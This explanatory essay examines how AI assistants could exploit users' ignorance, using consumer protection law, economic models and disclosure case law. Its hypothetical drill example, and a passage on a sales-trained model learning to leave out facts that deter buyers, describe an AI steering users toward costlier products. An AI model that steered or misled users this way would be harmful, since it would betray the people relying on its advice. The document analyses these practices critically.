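# Defining and auditing informational exploitation by AI systems with the tests of consumer protection law

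## What it means for an AI system to exploit what its users do not know

Informational exploitation means gaining at another person's expense because that person lacks a fact or an understanding that would have changed their choice. Used-car dealers, brokers and repair shops have long been able to do this, and economists, courts and regulators have developed ways to distinguish it from ordinary shrewd dealing. AI assistants now advise very large numbers of people, and some of the companies behind them earn money from advertisers. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether the older tests also work on language models, the AI systems that write the answers in assistants such as ChatGPT.

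Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to recommend a cordless drill. Two drills, priced at $89 and $119, would do the job about equally well, and the company running the assistant earns a commission on the more expensive one. The assistant has access to both prices, but recommends the $119 drill without mentioning the other. Although everything it says is true, the shopper who follows its recommendation spends $30 more than necessary.

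Whether this is exploitation depends on details the example leaves out. The shopper might have bought the more expensive drill anyway, seen a notice about commissions, or been able to check the price elsewhere in ten seconds.

Something close to the drill case already exists, though it seems to be rare. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 publicly reachable servers offering tools that AI agents call when they look things up or shop for a user, and found evidence of ads on 0.57% of them. Most of the ads that could be traced to a tool's operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission when somebody buys. Of the 6,499 ads in the test responses, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. The study did not verify payments, and it notes that an operator can earn a commission on a result the tool would have returned anyway. The findings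 show a motive to favour one product and a lack of labels, but they don't show that anyone got worse advice.

### What the system may know and the user may not

Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party knows something relevant that the other does not. An informational advantage is the benefit that the better-informed party can draw from this, fairly or unfairly. Here, a model counts as knowing a price, for example, if the price is in the text it is processing or if it gives the right figure when asked.

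The most familiar asymmetry concerns facts about the world or the product. A user may not know that an $89 drill exists, that a certain battery fails after a year, or that the free version of a program would be enough. Users could find out much of this themselves, but often they ask because searching would take more time than it is worth.

A system may also hold facts about the user, such as a budget, a deadline or a weakness for anything described as professional grade. Users know their own budgets, but they usually don't know what the system has inferred from their remarks or where those inferences go. For example, a shopper who mentions that the shelves must be up by Saturday has revealed that they may do little haggling or comparing.

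Users volunteer much of this information to chatbots. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a post aimed partly at advertisers, says that people tell ChatGPT what they want to accomplish, what matters to them and what constraints they face. OpenAI's advertising system uses this information, with a language model interpreting what a user wants across several turns of the conversation, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). *Tracking Conversations* (Wang, 2026) measured web tracking on 20 popular chatbots and found that 15 shared conversation addresses or chat identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. An identifier does not necessarily reveal what the user wrote, but it can help link a person's activity.

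Even a small clue about the user can change the ads a tool returns. Pouryousef and colleagues sent 171 ad-returning tools the same topics in different forms. Most tools received each topic once on its own and once as a request to buy. The researchers scored the overlap between two sets of ads from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.94. Changing only the intent behind it lowered the overlap by 0.40, almost as much as changing the topic did. Within each tool, the level of disclosure stayed the same even though the ads adapted to the buyer.

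Users may also not know the system's own aims and instructions. A company that builds a shopping assistant on someone else's model writes instructions that users do not normally see, and it might use them to tell the model to prefer partner brands. The commission on the $119 drill is another example, as is any tendency the model acquired in training, which even the people who trained it may not know about.

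Not knowing the system's aims makes the other gaps in a user's knowledge more dangerous. A shopper who knows about the commission can give the advice less weight, or ask for the cheapest drill that will do the job. A shopper who thinks the assistant is a neutral adviser has no reason to do either. Knowing about the commission doesn't reveal the price of the other drill, but it tells the shopper that looking might be worthwhile.

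### Who might be doing the exploiting

"The AI exploited its user" can describe several situations, which differ in who gains. The developer, the company that trained the model, might gain if the model favours the developer's products. The deployer, which offers the model to users and sets its instructions, receives the commission in the drill case. One company may be both, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT.

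An advertiser may pay either of them for influence. Morris (2025) reports in *Elon Musk, longtime defender of open-source AI, is bringing advertising* that Musk's chatbot Grok would let advertisers pay for a place in its suggestions. Sellers can also try to influence suggestions without paying, by writing product pages that sway models.

The remaining candidate is the model itself, acting on goals it picked up in training. If a developer rewards an AI sales assistant for completed purchases, the model might learn to leave out facts that put buyers off, even if nobody at the company told it to or wanted it to.

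Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish between paid advertising, a platform's favouring of its own products, and steering by outsiders without the platform's cooperation. Steering means shaping a model's questions, wording or recommendations toward an aim other than the user's. They argue that the three can look alike from outside but call for different responses: disclosure for advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-favouring, and better platform security for steering by outsiders. That seems right, and it is a reason to establish what happened to the user before asking who is to blame.

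How likely each candidate is depends on incentives. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law and policy clinic, describes the advertiser as a second customer, and the one with the real money. It predicts that the developer will start shaping users to suit advertisers instead of improving the tool for users. Qiu and Mei note an opposing incentive, which is that a platform depends on its users' trust and loses if they come to suspect the answers. But that incentive protects users less against steering they don't notice, as happened with the shopper and the $119 drill.

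None of this requires a claim that a model has intentions. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u stands for the user's preferences and c for the context, such as the conversation so far. π is a commercial intervention, for instance an instruction to favour a partner brand, and ∅ means no intervention. The "do" means that somebody sets the condition rather than merely observing it. For the drills, one could ask the assistant the shopper's question 1,000 times with the commission arrangement in its instructions and 1,000 times without. If the assistant picks the $119 drill 700 times in one condition and 400 times in the other, the influence is 0.3. This result does not depend on whether the model schemes, follows orders or has no inner life.

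The formula measures influence, which can be benign, so a shift of 0.3 toward a better drill would get the same score. It also cannot detect goals from training if the comparison uses the same trained model on both sides. A model that had learned to recommend expensive drills would do so with or without the commission, and the difference could be zero.

### Why knowing more is not the wrong

People go to doctors, mechanics and tax advisers because these experts know more than they do. A rule against any informational advantage would forbid expertise, including the knowledge that makes an AI assistant useful. In the drill case, the assistant could have used the same knowledge to save the shopper $30 by recommending the cheaper model, but it used that knowledge to the shopper's detriment.

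A commercial incentive doesn't by itself show that a system is exploiting its users either. Showing someone who needs a drill an advertisement for a good one at a fair price may leave everyone better off. Qiu and Mei grant that users with little time and too much information may benefit when a system brings up relevant products. They see the hard problem as telling useful help from influence shaped by a conflict of interest.

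Information asymmetries can also cause harm without exploitation. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list them among seven risk factors in systems where many AI agents interact. They note that private information can lead to conflict between agents with competing goals and to coordination failures between agents that share a goal. For example, two purchasing agents working for the same firm might each order the month's paper because neither knows about the other's order. The firm would end up with too much paper, although neither agent had exploited anyone.

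So a test for exploitation has to consider what the better-informed party did with the fact, and what the other party would have done if they had known it. It also has to allow for omissions, because no adviser can mention everything. An assistant that listed every drill on the market, with all their faults, would serve the shopper worse than one that selected what to mention.

### Consumer protection law and its enforcers

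Consumer protection law governs how businesses may treat people who buy for private purposes. It covers things like false advertising, concealed fees and one-sided contract terms. Much of it starts from the observation that buyers usually know less than sellers, and the standard remedy is to make sellers disclose information.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer against deceptive and unfair practices across most of the economy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau covers loans, cards and other financial products, and state attorneys general bring cases under their own states' laws. In the European Union, member states share most of their consumer protection rules, but national bodies such as Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, do most of the enforcement. The European Commission coordinates cross-border cases and directly supervises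 the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations asked the FTC to investigate and suspend Meta's plan to use what people tell its chatbots to personalise advertising.

Consumer protection law appeals to people who want to define bad model behaviour because its tests generally require no proof that the seller meant any harm. Broadly, they depend on whether a practice misleads consumers, injures them or takes unreasonable advantage of what they do not understand. Legislators and courts designed these tests for companies, whose intentions, like a model's, are hard to establish. Regulators have spent decades showing that a phrase or a screen layout changed what people chose, and some of their methods should carry over to a model's answers. Existing legal tests also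 have an advantage over a developer's own definition of manipulation, which the developer is likely to write so that its products pass.

Consumer protection law fits AI systems imperfectly, as its disclosure rules show. The FTC requires advertisers to make disclosures clear and conspicuous. The Digital Services Act requires every ad to be recognisable as advertising, to name the party behind it and to explain why the user was chosen to see it. Both rules assume that a person sees the ad with its label beside it. Pouryousef and colleagues explain that when an ad arrives through a tool, the label is just more text for the model to read, and whether it reaches the user depends on what the model writes.

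### Advertising arrives in the chatbots

Assistants largely acquired commercial interests in 2025 and 2026, which makes this a practical concern. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) dates the first advertising experiments at Perplexity, an AI search company, to 2024, with Microsoft's Copilot following a few months later. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. Meta announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its assistant to help determine which ads people see in their feeds. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was to stop using the assistant.

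OpenAI announced its own plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). OpenAI began testing the ads in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free and cheapest paid tiers. By the end of August, ChatGPT ads were available in more than 40 countries and bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, OpenAI confirmed another ad format, which appears while the app is generating an image (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). Google may be changing course. On 5 December, Dosi (2026) reported in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* that a Google DeepMind job listing revealed a plan for Gemini ads based on users' conversations. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

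According to the companies that make them, the large chatbots do not do what the drill assistant did. OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads are clearly labelled and separate from the answer, and that they do not influence it. Qiu and Mei reviewed the official documentation of the major assistants as of May 2026 and found the same general pattern of separate, labelled units. They found no public description of a production system that auctions space inside the generated text. But these are the companies' own descriptions, and an outsider who sees only the answers cannot easily check them.

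The promises also do not bind anyone else. A business that builds an assistant on a rented model can instruct it in a single line to favour a sponsor, roughly as researchers did in a series of flight-booking experiments. Separating ads from answers also does not prevent facts about the user from being used to choose the ads. OpenAI says its choice of ad can draw on the current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. The shopper who wrote that the shelves must be up by Saturday may get an honest answer about drills, with an ad below it that was chosen using that deadline.

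## How economists separate useful private information from harmful private information

The shopper who bought the $119 drill instead of the $89 one was $30 worse off, but an economist would also ask where the $30 went. If the two drills cost the same to make, the seller and the company that earned the commission received all $30. Economists call that a transfer, because one side gained what the other lost. If the $119 drill cost $25 more to make, only $5 was a transfer, and the other $25 was spent on materials and labour that did not benefit the shopper.

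The surplus from a trade is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Much of the economics of information is about surplus that is lost because one side knows more than the other. Such a loss does not by itself show that the better-informed side wronged anyone.

### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens to a used-car market when only the sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons" in American slang). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution in its field when explaining that year's Nobel prize in economics.

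To illustrate the argument with simple numbers, let q stand for a car's quality, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An owner values the car at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q, so every car should be sold. If one unit of value is $10,000, the best car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer.

If the going price is $6,000, owners who value their cars above that keep them. The cars on offer are worth between nothing and $6,000 to their owners, or $3,000 on average, which makes them worth $4,500 on average to a buyer. A buyer who works this out will refuse to pay $6,000. But if the price drops to $4,500, owners who value their cars above that withdraw too, and the average car on offer is worth only $3,375 to a buyer.

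At a price p between 0 and 1, only owners of cars with quality q below p will sell. The average quality on offer is p/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, less than the price. Above a price of 1, every owner will sell, but the average car is still worth only 0.75 to a buyer. So a careful buyer should not buy at any positive price. This is adverse selection, in which what people trade in a market gets worse because one side cannot observe quality or risk.

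Sellers in this market gain nothing from their private information. If everybody could see quality, all the cars would be sold, for an average gain of $2,500 each. Instead, owners keep cars that buyers value more. Even the owners of lemons lose, since a car worth $1,000 to its owner would be worth $1,500 to a buyer who knew its quality.

Lost trade is therefore a reason to condemn the outcome, but it doesn't show that anyone did wrong, since nobody lied or profited. The natural remedy is to make quality visible, and a $200 inspection would restore nearly all of the trade. The harm from buyers' ignorance also depends on how much more they value the cars than owners do. If buyers valued cars at 2.5 times what owners did, the average car offered at price p would be worth 1.25p to them, and the market would survive even if buyers knew no more about quality.

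Something similar could happen to AI assistants. If users can't tell a neutral assistant from a steered one, they won't pay much extra for neutrality, and developers will have little reason to supply it.

### When data give the seller the better information

In textbook insurance, buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. People applying for health cover, for example, know their habits and family history. If everyone is charged the same premium, people who expect to claim find the policy a bargain, and those who don't tend to drop out. Insurers respond by offering full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one, and customers sort themselves by risk when they choose between the two.

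Large datasets can reverse this. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models an insurer that knows a statistical pattern its customers cannot see. Customers know whether their own lifestyle is disciplined or indulgent. Neither side observes whether a particular customer has a physical vulnerability, but the insurer knows from population data how often it occurs with each lifestyle.

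Some invented figures show why the pattern matters. Half of the customers are disciplined, and half of all customers have the vulnerability. Their expected losses per year are:

| | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disciplined | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Indulgent | $2,000 | $4,000 |

If the vulnerability is equally common in both groups, a disciplined customer should expect to lose $2,000 and an indulgent one $3,000. If three quarters of the disciplined customers have it and only a quarter of the indulgent ones do, customers in both groups should expect to lose $2,500 each. If all of the disciplined customers have it and none of the indulgent ones do, a disciplined customer should expect to lose $3,000 and an indulgent one $2,000. Customers can't tell which of these cases applies, even though they know their own habits perfectly well.

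The insurer profits most when customers believe they are in the $2,500 world. There, a customer's knowledge of their own habits is worth nothing, so the insurer doesn't have to offer better terms for customers to reveal it. But the menu of policies can reveal the pattern, because the insurer would tailor its offers finely only if the groups differed. Brunnermeier and colleagues prove that an insurer facing customers who draw every correct inference should hide the pattern completely in one range of cases and reveal it completely in the rest. When the insurer hides the pattern, everybody gets full cover and the insurer keeps the entire surplus.

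Customers who reason less carefully can do worse. Brunnermeier and colleagues consider a gullible customer, who believes whatever the insurer claims about the pattern. The insurer then does best by reporting roughly the opposite of the truth. Suppose only a quarter of disciplined people are vulnerable, so their expected loss is $1,500. The insurer would tell them that people like them are all vulnerable, and sell them generous cover priced for a $3,000 risk. The indulgent, who need the cover, would buy little. They suggest a way to look for this in real markets. If the most generous cover goes to the people least likely to claim, customers are probably failing to infer what the insurer knows.

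The paper also compares two remedies. Competition from ordinary insurers that lack the data raises both customers' surplus and total surplus. Forcing the insurer to publish its statistics also helps customers, but it lowers total surplus. This is probably because customers then know which group is riskier, so the insurer goes back to sorting them, and some end up with only partial cover. Someone who counted only total surplus would therefore let the insurer keep its statistics private. These results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how much actual insurers exploit such patterns.

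### Hidden add-on prices

Gabaix and Laibson (2006) showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* that competition can fail to protect ill-informed customers, even when advertising is free. Their result counters the common argument that competition will protect these customers because a rival can win business by exposing the trick.

Their example is a hotel room that costs $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on extras like parking and room service, which are assumed for simplicity to cost the hotel nothing. If all guests behave this way, competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80, because the $20 from extras covers the rest of the cost.

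Now suppose a rival opens, charges $100 with free extras, and advertises the difference. Guests who see the advertising learn that the first hotel's extras are overpriced, and that they can avoid them by bringing a phone and taking a taxi, which is about $10 worth of trouble. The $80 room then effectively costs them $90, less than the rival's $100, so they stay with the first hotel. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Customers who learn to avoid a mistake become less profitable, so no firm wants to teach them.

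When all the guests are naive, they each pay $100 for a stay that costs the hotel $100, so no guest subsidises another. The subsidy appears when some guests are sophisticated. Suppose three in four are naive. The average guest then brings in $15 from extras, so competition pushes the room price down to $85. A naive guest pays $105 in total. A sophisticated guest pays the hotel $85 and spends $10 worth of effort avoiding the extras, for a total of $95. Three naive guests overpay by $5 each, and their $15 covers the fourth guest's discount. But $10 of that discount is wasted on the effort of avoiding extras that cost nothing to supply.

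The hotel makes no profit from this, because competition forces it to pass the naive guests' money on to other customers. An investigator who looked only for unusual profits would therefore miss the exploitation.

The scheme fails if too few guests are naive. At 40% naive, the room costs $92, a sophisticated guest pays $102 in total, and the transparent rival wins the business. In the model, hiding can persist when the share of naive customers is greater than e/p̄, where e is the cost of avoiding the add-on and p̄ is the most the firm can charge for it. Here that threshold is 10/20, or one half.

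AI assistants that help some travellers can therefore make others worse off. If assistants warned some travellers and the naive share fell from 75% to 60%, the room price would rise to $88, and the remaining naive guests would pay $108 instead of $105. Helping more travellers would keep making things worse for the rest until the naive share dropped below half. If assistants also arranged the alternatives, so that avoiding the extras took only $4 worth of trouble, that threshold would fall to one in five, making the hidden charges harder to get rid of.

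There is decent evidence that customers overlook add-ons. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that 3% of printer owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although ink costs about ten times as much as the printer over its life. They also describe an experiment in which MBA students avoided funds with high fees only when the researchers spelled the fees out. Customers do learn, and they pay their banks less in add-on fees the longer they have been customers. But new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new fees. Hotel guests at least see the parking charge at checkout, whereas buyers of credence goods, such as many repairs and treatments, can't judge what they got even afterwards.

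Gabaix and Laibson are cautious about remedies. They note that disclosure rules for credit cards and mortgages have had mixed success, and that a bank account has too many possible fees to summarize in a single figure.

### Prices fitted to the buyer

Firms can also personalise prices, using personal data to estimate what each customer will pay and charging accordingly. Bar-Gill (2019) argues in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* that the effects depend on whether people are willing to pay a lot because the product is worth a lot to them or because they wrongly believe that it is.

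Suppose a gym with no local competitor spends $400 a year on each member. Three people correctly value a year's membership at $1,000, $800 and $500. If the gym must charge everyone the same price, it profits most by charging $800. Two people join, one of them pays $200 less than membership is worth to them, and the gym makes a profit of $800. The third person doesn't join, although membership is worth $100 more to them than it costs the gym to provide.

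With personalised prices, the gym charges $1,000, $800 and $500. All three customers join, and the total surplus rises from $1,000 to $1,100. The gym takes all of it, and the first member loses the $200 bargain. Prices fitted to true values therefore increase the total surplus but leave customers with less of it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much one cares about who gets the money.

A fourth person would go about once a month, which makes membership worth $300 to them, but they sincerely expect to go every week and would pay up to $600. At the single price of $800 they don't join, so the mistake is harmless. With personalised pricing, the gym charges them $600 and gains $200, while they lose $300. The $100 difference is wasted, because the gym spent $400 providing something worth $300.

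Mistakes about price have the same effect. In Bar-Gill's example, a customer values a credit card at $60 a year and expects to pay only the $50 annual fee. The customer then incurs two $25 late fees, so the card costs $100.

Bar-Gill points out that a seller needs to know only the total a person is willing to pay, errors included, so the gym doesn't need to know that its fourth customer is too optimistic. An algorithm that adjusts prices to maximise profit will therefore charge more to people who overestimate a product's value, just as it does to people who really value it that much, without anyone deciding that it should. The same is probably true of a language model trained to close sales.

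Mistakes don't always reduce total surplus. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price sells too little, and customers who overrate the product buy more of it. Bar-Gill shows that these extra purchases can make up some of the shortfall, though the customers pay more and may lose overall.

Bar-Gill's proposed remedies are also tailored to each buyer. Regulators could cap each price at what the product is really worth to that buyer, or require sellers to disclose that value to the buyer. The gym could tell the fourth customer how often similar people attend. Bar-Gill concedes that sellers may not have this information, and they have little reason to collect it.

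### The US position on personalised pricing

On 19 August 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). The agency acknowledges that Congress has not empowered it to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. Under the proposal, where shoppers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their personal data, a seller that personalises it should clearly disclose that it does so, on what basis, and from which types of data. The FTC thinks a seller that fails to do this is likely to violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Telling customers only that a price was "specially selected" for them would probably not be enough.

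The FTC gives seven examples of undisclosed pricing that would concern it. They include a hotel that charges a guest more because its data suggest they are travelling to a funeral, a grocery chain that charges households with several children more for milk, and a ride-hailing company that charges people more if they don't have a competitor's app.

These customers wrongly assume that everyone is charged the same price. They may still be right about what they are buying, as the mourner is about needing the room. The FTC argues that if they knew prices varied, they could shop elsewhere or use a private browser. Disclosure can correct the mistake about price, but not the kind of mistake that worries Bar-Gill. The fourth gym customer could read a perfect notice about estimated willingness to pay and still expect to go every week. The FTC declined to take a position on whether some personalised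 prices are unfair even when fully disclosed.

FoodNavigator's *Feds threaten prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing* (2026) reports that Consumer Reports wants a ban and argues that disclosure is useful only if people can see whether they paid more or less than others. Seeing this would help the mourner, but it might falsely reassure the fourth gym customer, who pays $600 when the usual price is $800 and is still the one who loses. Ars Technica's *Personalized pricing is "abhorrent," but FTC limits may increase costs, critics say* (2026) reports fears that limits could end discounts people depend on. The FTC reads the limited research as showing that personalised pricing probably raises profits, helps some customers at the expense of others, and becomes less likely to benefit customers as it grows more sophisticated.

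The proposal is nonbinding guidance. Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026), a critical commentary, still prefers it to the binding federal regulation that the FTC had suggested earlier. The FTC extended the comment deadline to 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). A separate petition seeks a binding FTC rule requiring companies to disclose when they use AI for commercial profiling and price manipulation. The agency took comments on the petition until 23 February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Petition To Require AI Disclosure* (2026), and was then to decide whether to grant it.

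New York and New Jersey have passed laws specifically on personalised pricing, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes aggressive enforcement in both states and in Maryland and Connecticut.

The FTC's proposal leaves a gap for AI assistants because it deals only with prices. It would apply if an assistant quoted a higher price to the shopper whose shelves had to be up by Saturday. But the assistant could get much the same result by showing that shopper the $119 drill and a more patient shopper the $89 drill, with each drill priced the same for everyone. The FTC could still act under its general powers, but the proposed statement would be little help.

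### Where the economic criteria disagree

When somebody uses private information, economists can check whether surplus was lost, whether money moved from one side to the other, and whether one side's gain depended on the other's mistake. All three are true of the fourth gym customer's case, but the used-car market shows that they don't always occur together.

Suppose Akerlof's buyers are trusting. They know that the average car in the country is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to them, but they don't realize that the best cars will stay off the market. They bid the price up to $7,500. Owners who value their cars at less than that sell them. The average car sold is worth $3,750 to its seller and $5,625 to its buyer, so the average buyer loses $1,875 while the average seller gains $3,750.

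The buyers' mistake clearly increases total surplus, because each sale creates $1,875 on average and careful buyers would have bought nothing. Anybody who cared only about total surplus would want to keep the buyers uninformed. Yet the sellers' gain depends entirely on that mistake, and would disappear if somebody told the buyers which cars come onto the market at $7,500. The size of the transfer doesn't show whether the sellers' use of private information is harmful either, because the gym also took money from the member who knew exactly what $1,000 was buying.

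Dependence on a mistake is the criterion closest to what people mean by exploitation, since it identifies both a loser and a gainer. But it doesn't show who is responsible. The owner of a $2,000 car who accepted $7,500 told no lies and didn't cause the buyer's mistake. These calculations can't determine whether the owner had a duty to speak up.

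## When the better-informed party has a duty to speak

When American lawyers consider whether someone has a duty to speak, they usually start with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), in which the buyer knew more than the seller.

In February 1815, a British blockade was holding down the price of tobacco in New Orleans. On the evening of the 18th, a merchant named Hector Organ bargained with Francis Girault, of the trading firm Peter Laidlaw & Co., for 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco, but they did not agree on a price. That night, three men arrived from the British fleet with news of a peace treaty. One of them had a brother who was to share the profits of Organ's purchase, and the brother told Organ. Soon after sunrise, Organ called on Girault, who had not heard about the treaty. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ bought the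 tobacco for $7,544.69 without mentioning the treaty. The news raised the tobacco's value by 30 to 50%, or roughly $2,300 to $3,800.

Laidlaw & Co. took the tobacco back and Organ sued. The trial judge told the jury to find for Organ because there was no evidence that he had misled Girault. In the Supreme Court, the sellers' lawyer argued that staying silent when asked a direct question amounted to giving a false answer. Organ's lawyer replied that Organ had done nothing worse than get up early, and that his silence could as easily have meant yes as no.

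Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Organ did not have to volunteer the news, because it would be hard to set limits to such a duty where both sides had equal access to the information. But each side had to avoid saying or doing "anything tending to impose upon the other", where "impose upon" meant deceive. The Court ordered a new trial because the jury should have decided whether Organ had done that. Organ therefore lost this round, though people tend to remember the case as a victory for the silent buyer.

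Marshall's reason for permitting silence was practical. There is also good reason to be stricter about misleading answers than about silence, because a seller who gets no reply to a question can wait a day or ask somebody else, whereas a misleading answer leads the seller to stop looking.

A long footnote in the published case discusses an ancient version of the problem, in which Cicero's corn merchant reaches famine-stricken Rhodes knowing that more grain ships are close behind. The French jurist Pothier, whom the footnote translates, thought that no court would make the merchant tell the buyers, but he still found it hard to excuse someone who charged 100 livres for corn that would be worth 20 in two days.

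### Rewarding people who find things out

Marshall did not state a general principle, and scholars have since proposed several. Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, argued that the law should consider how a person acquired the information. Information is deliberately acquired if getting it involved costs, including the cost of becoming an expert, that the person would not have incurred without some prospect of finding it. It is casually acquired if the person would have incurred the same costs anyway, as when a businessman overhears something on a bus.

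Suppose a geologist can survey a farm from the air for $50,000. One farm in ten has ore that makes it worth $1 million, and farms without known ore sell for $100,000. If the geologist can buy the farm without telling the farmer about the ore, each discovery is worth $900,000, so the average survey brings in $90,000 and makes a profit of $40,000. If the geologist has to tell the farmer, the farmer will ask for close to $1 million. Nobody will then pay to survey other people's land, and the ore will probably stay in the ground. The man on the bus spent nothing to learn about the ore, so making him tell the farmer would not discourage surveys.

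Organ learned his news more like the man on the bus than like the geologist. Kronman conceded this, but thought that courts could not investigate how each person had learned each fact. He thought they should instead set one rule for each type of case, and that market news usually comes from a deliberate search.

*Common-Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission* (Krawiec and Zeiler, 2005) checked such claims against 466 American court decisions. Only 14 involved market conditions or other outside circumstances, and in eight of those the informed party had acquired the information casually. Kronman was right about hidden defects, which people had discovered casually in 54 of 60 cases.

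The study also estimated how several factors affect the odds that a court will find a duty to disclose. With other features of the case held constant, telling a half-truth multiplied the odds by about 17, and a confidential relationship multiplied them by about 14. The odds were about three times as high when the uninformed party was a buyer instead of a seller. They roughly doubled when the informed party had acquired the information casually, but this effect disappeared in some versions of the analysis and was clearer when the other side also lacked equal access to the information. Judges seem to care much more about how people behaved than about how they learned what they knew. These figures describe only litigated cases, because the data exclude disputes that settled out of court.

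Another problem is that some information creates value and some only redistributes it. The geologist's survey leads to a mine that would not otherwise exist. Organ's early news did little except move money from one side to the other, since a handbill was about to announce the peace to the whole city. A merchant who hired a fast boat to meet the fleet an hour earlier would have acquired the news deliberately, but the cost of the boat would have been a waste. Kronman limited the argument to socially useful information, which answers the objection in principle but leaves Organ without much of a defence. *Mistake in Contract*, a conference paper drawing on law-and-economics textbooks, argues that people who search for information should be protected if it is productive and made to disclose it if it is redistributive. It argues that there is no economic need to protect people who learn something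 by luck, and that their case raises at most a question of fairness. In practice, many facts both create and redistribute value. Early news of peace, for example, could also have prompted a merchant to load ships sooner.

Kronman's argument is a weaker defense for AI companies than it may seem. Developers spend a great deal to make assistants knowledgeable, but they earn the money back by sharing that knowledge with users. A duty to mention the $89 drill would not remove their reason for having the assistant know about it. If the assistant knows that the shelves must be up by Saturday, it can create value by helping the shopper find a drill that is in stock. Using the deadline to guess how little the shopper will compare prices only redistributes money.

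### When silence counts as deception

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, treats silence as equivalent to a false statement in some situations. A house seller who says that a roofer came last year, knowing that the roof still leaks, has told a half-truth and must disclose the leak. People must also correct the other party's mistake about a basic assumption of the deal if they know of it and fair dealing requires them to speak. For example, an art dealer who sees that a customer has mistaken a copy for the original must say so. People in a relationship of trust, such as lawyers and their clients, have to tell each other much more than strangers do.

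These rules don't apply neatly to the drill assistant, because the shopper buys the drill from a shop and the assistant only recommends it. The half-truth is the closest analogy, since assistants exist to answer questions and are rarely silent in the way Organ was. If a shopper asks which drill to buy and the assistant says that the $119 one will do the job well, most people would infer that a much cheaper drill would not do it as well. Organ would have misled Girault in a similar way if he had answered him with a true remark about how slow trade had been.

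The shopper's ignorance of other prices is probably not a mistake about a basic assumption. A false belief that the adviser is neutral might be, since that belief is the shopper's reason for listening to it. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele distinguishes between shallow secrets, whose existence the other side at least suspects, and deep secrets, whose existence it does not suspect. According to *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law*, a review of Scheppele's book, the theory predicts that courts will require disclosure of deep secrets, but of shallow ones only if the two sides had very unequal chances of finding out. Girault suspected that there might be news, so that secret was shallow. The shopper knows that other drills exist but may never have thought about a commission, in which case the commission is a deep secret.

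Whether an assistant is in a relationship of trust depends on the conversation. Someone who asks it for a synonym is hardly relying on it, but someone who describes their debts and asks which loan to take is treating it like a financial adviser. US consumer finance law separately forbids taking unreasonable advantage of reasonable reliance. The same person may make both requests within an hour, so any single label for the relationship will be too strict for some conversations or too lax for others.

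A duty to speak also has drawbacks. Craswell's *Taking Information Seriously* points out that disclosing one fact can distract people from more important ones, which makes it hard to say afterwards what somebody should have disclosed.

### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to act loyally on another person's behalf. Doctors, lawyers and accountants, for example, owe their clients care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, argues that companies that hold people's data, such as Facebook and Google, should owe their users similar duties. Part of Balkin's aim is to design privacy rules that can survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

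Balkin and Zittrain argue that these companies resemble the older professions because people can hardly do without them and give them information that could be used against the people who provide it. The companies can also monitor their users far more closely than users can monitor them. In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill that largely followed the proposal.

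Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that this would work. Their main objection is that Facebook's directors already owe a duty of loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users because the company's money comes from advertisers. Balkin has ruled out dismantling the advertising model, and Khan and Pozen find it hard to see how else the conflict could be resolved in users' favour.

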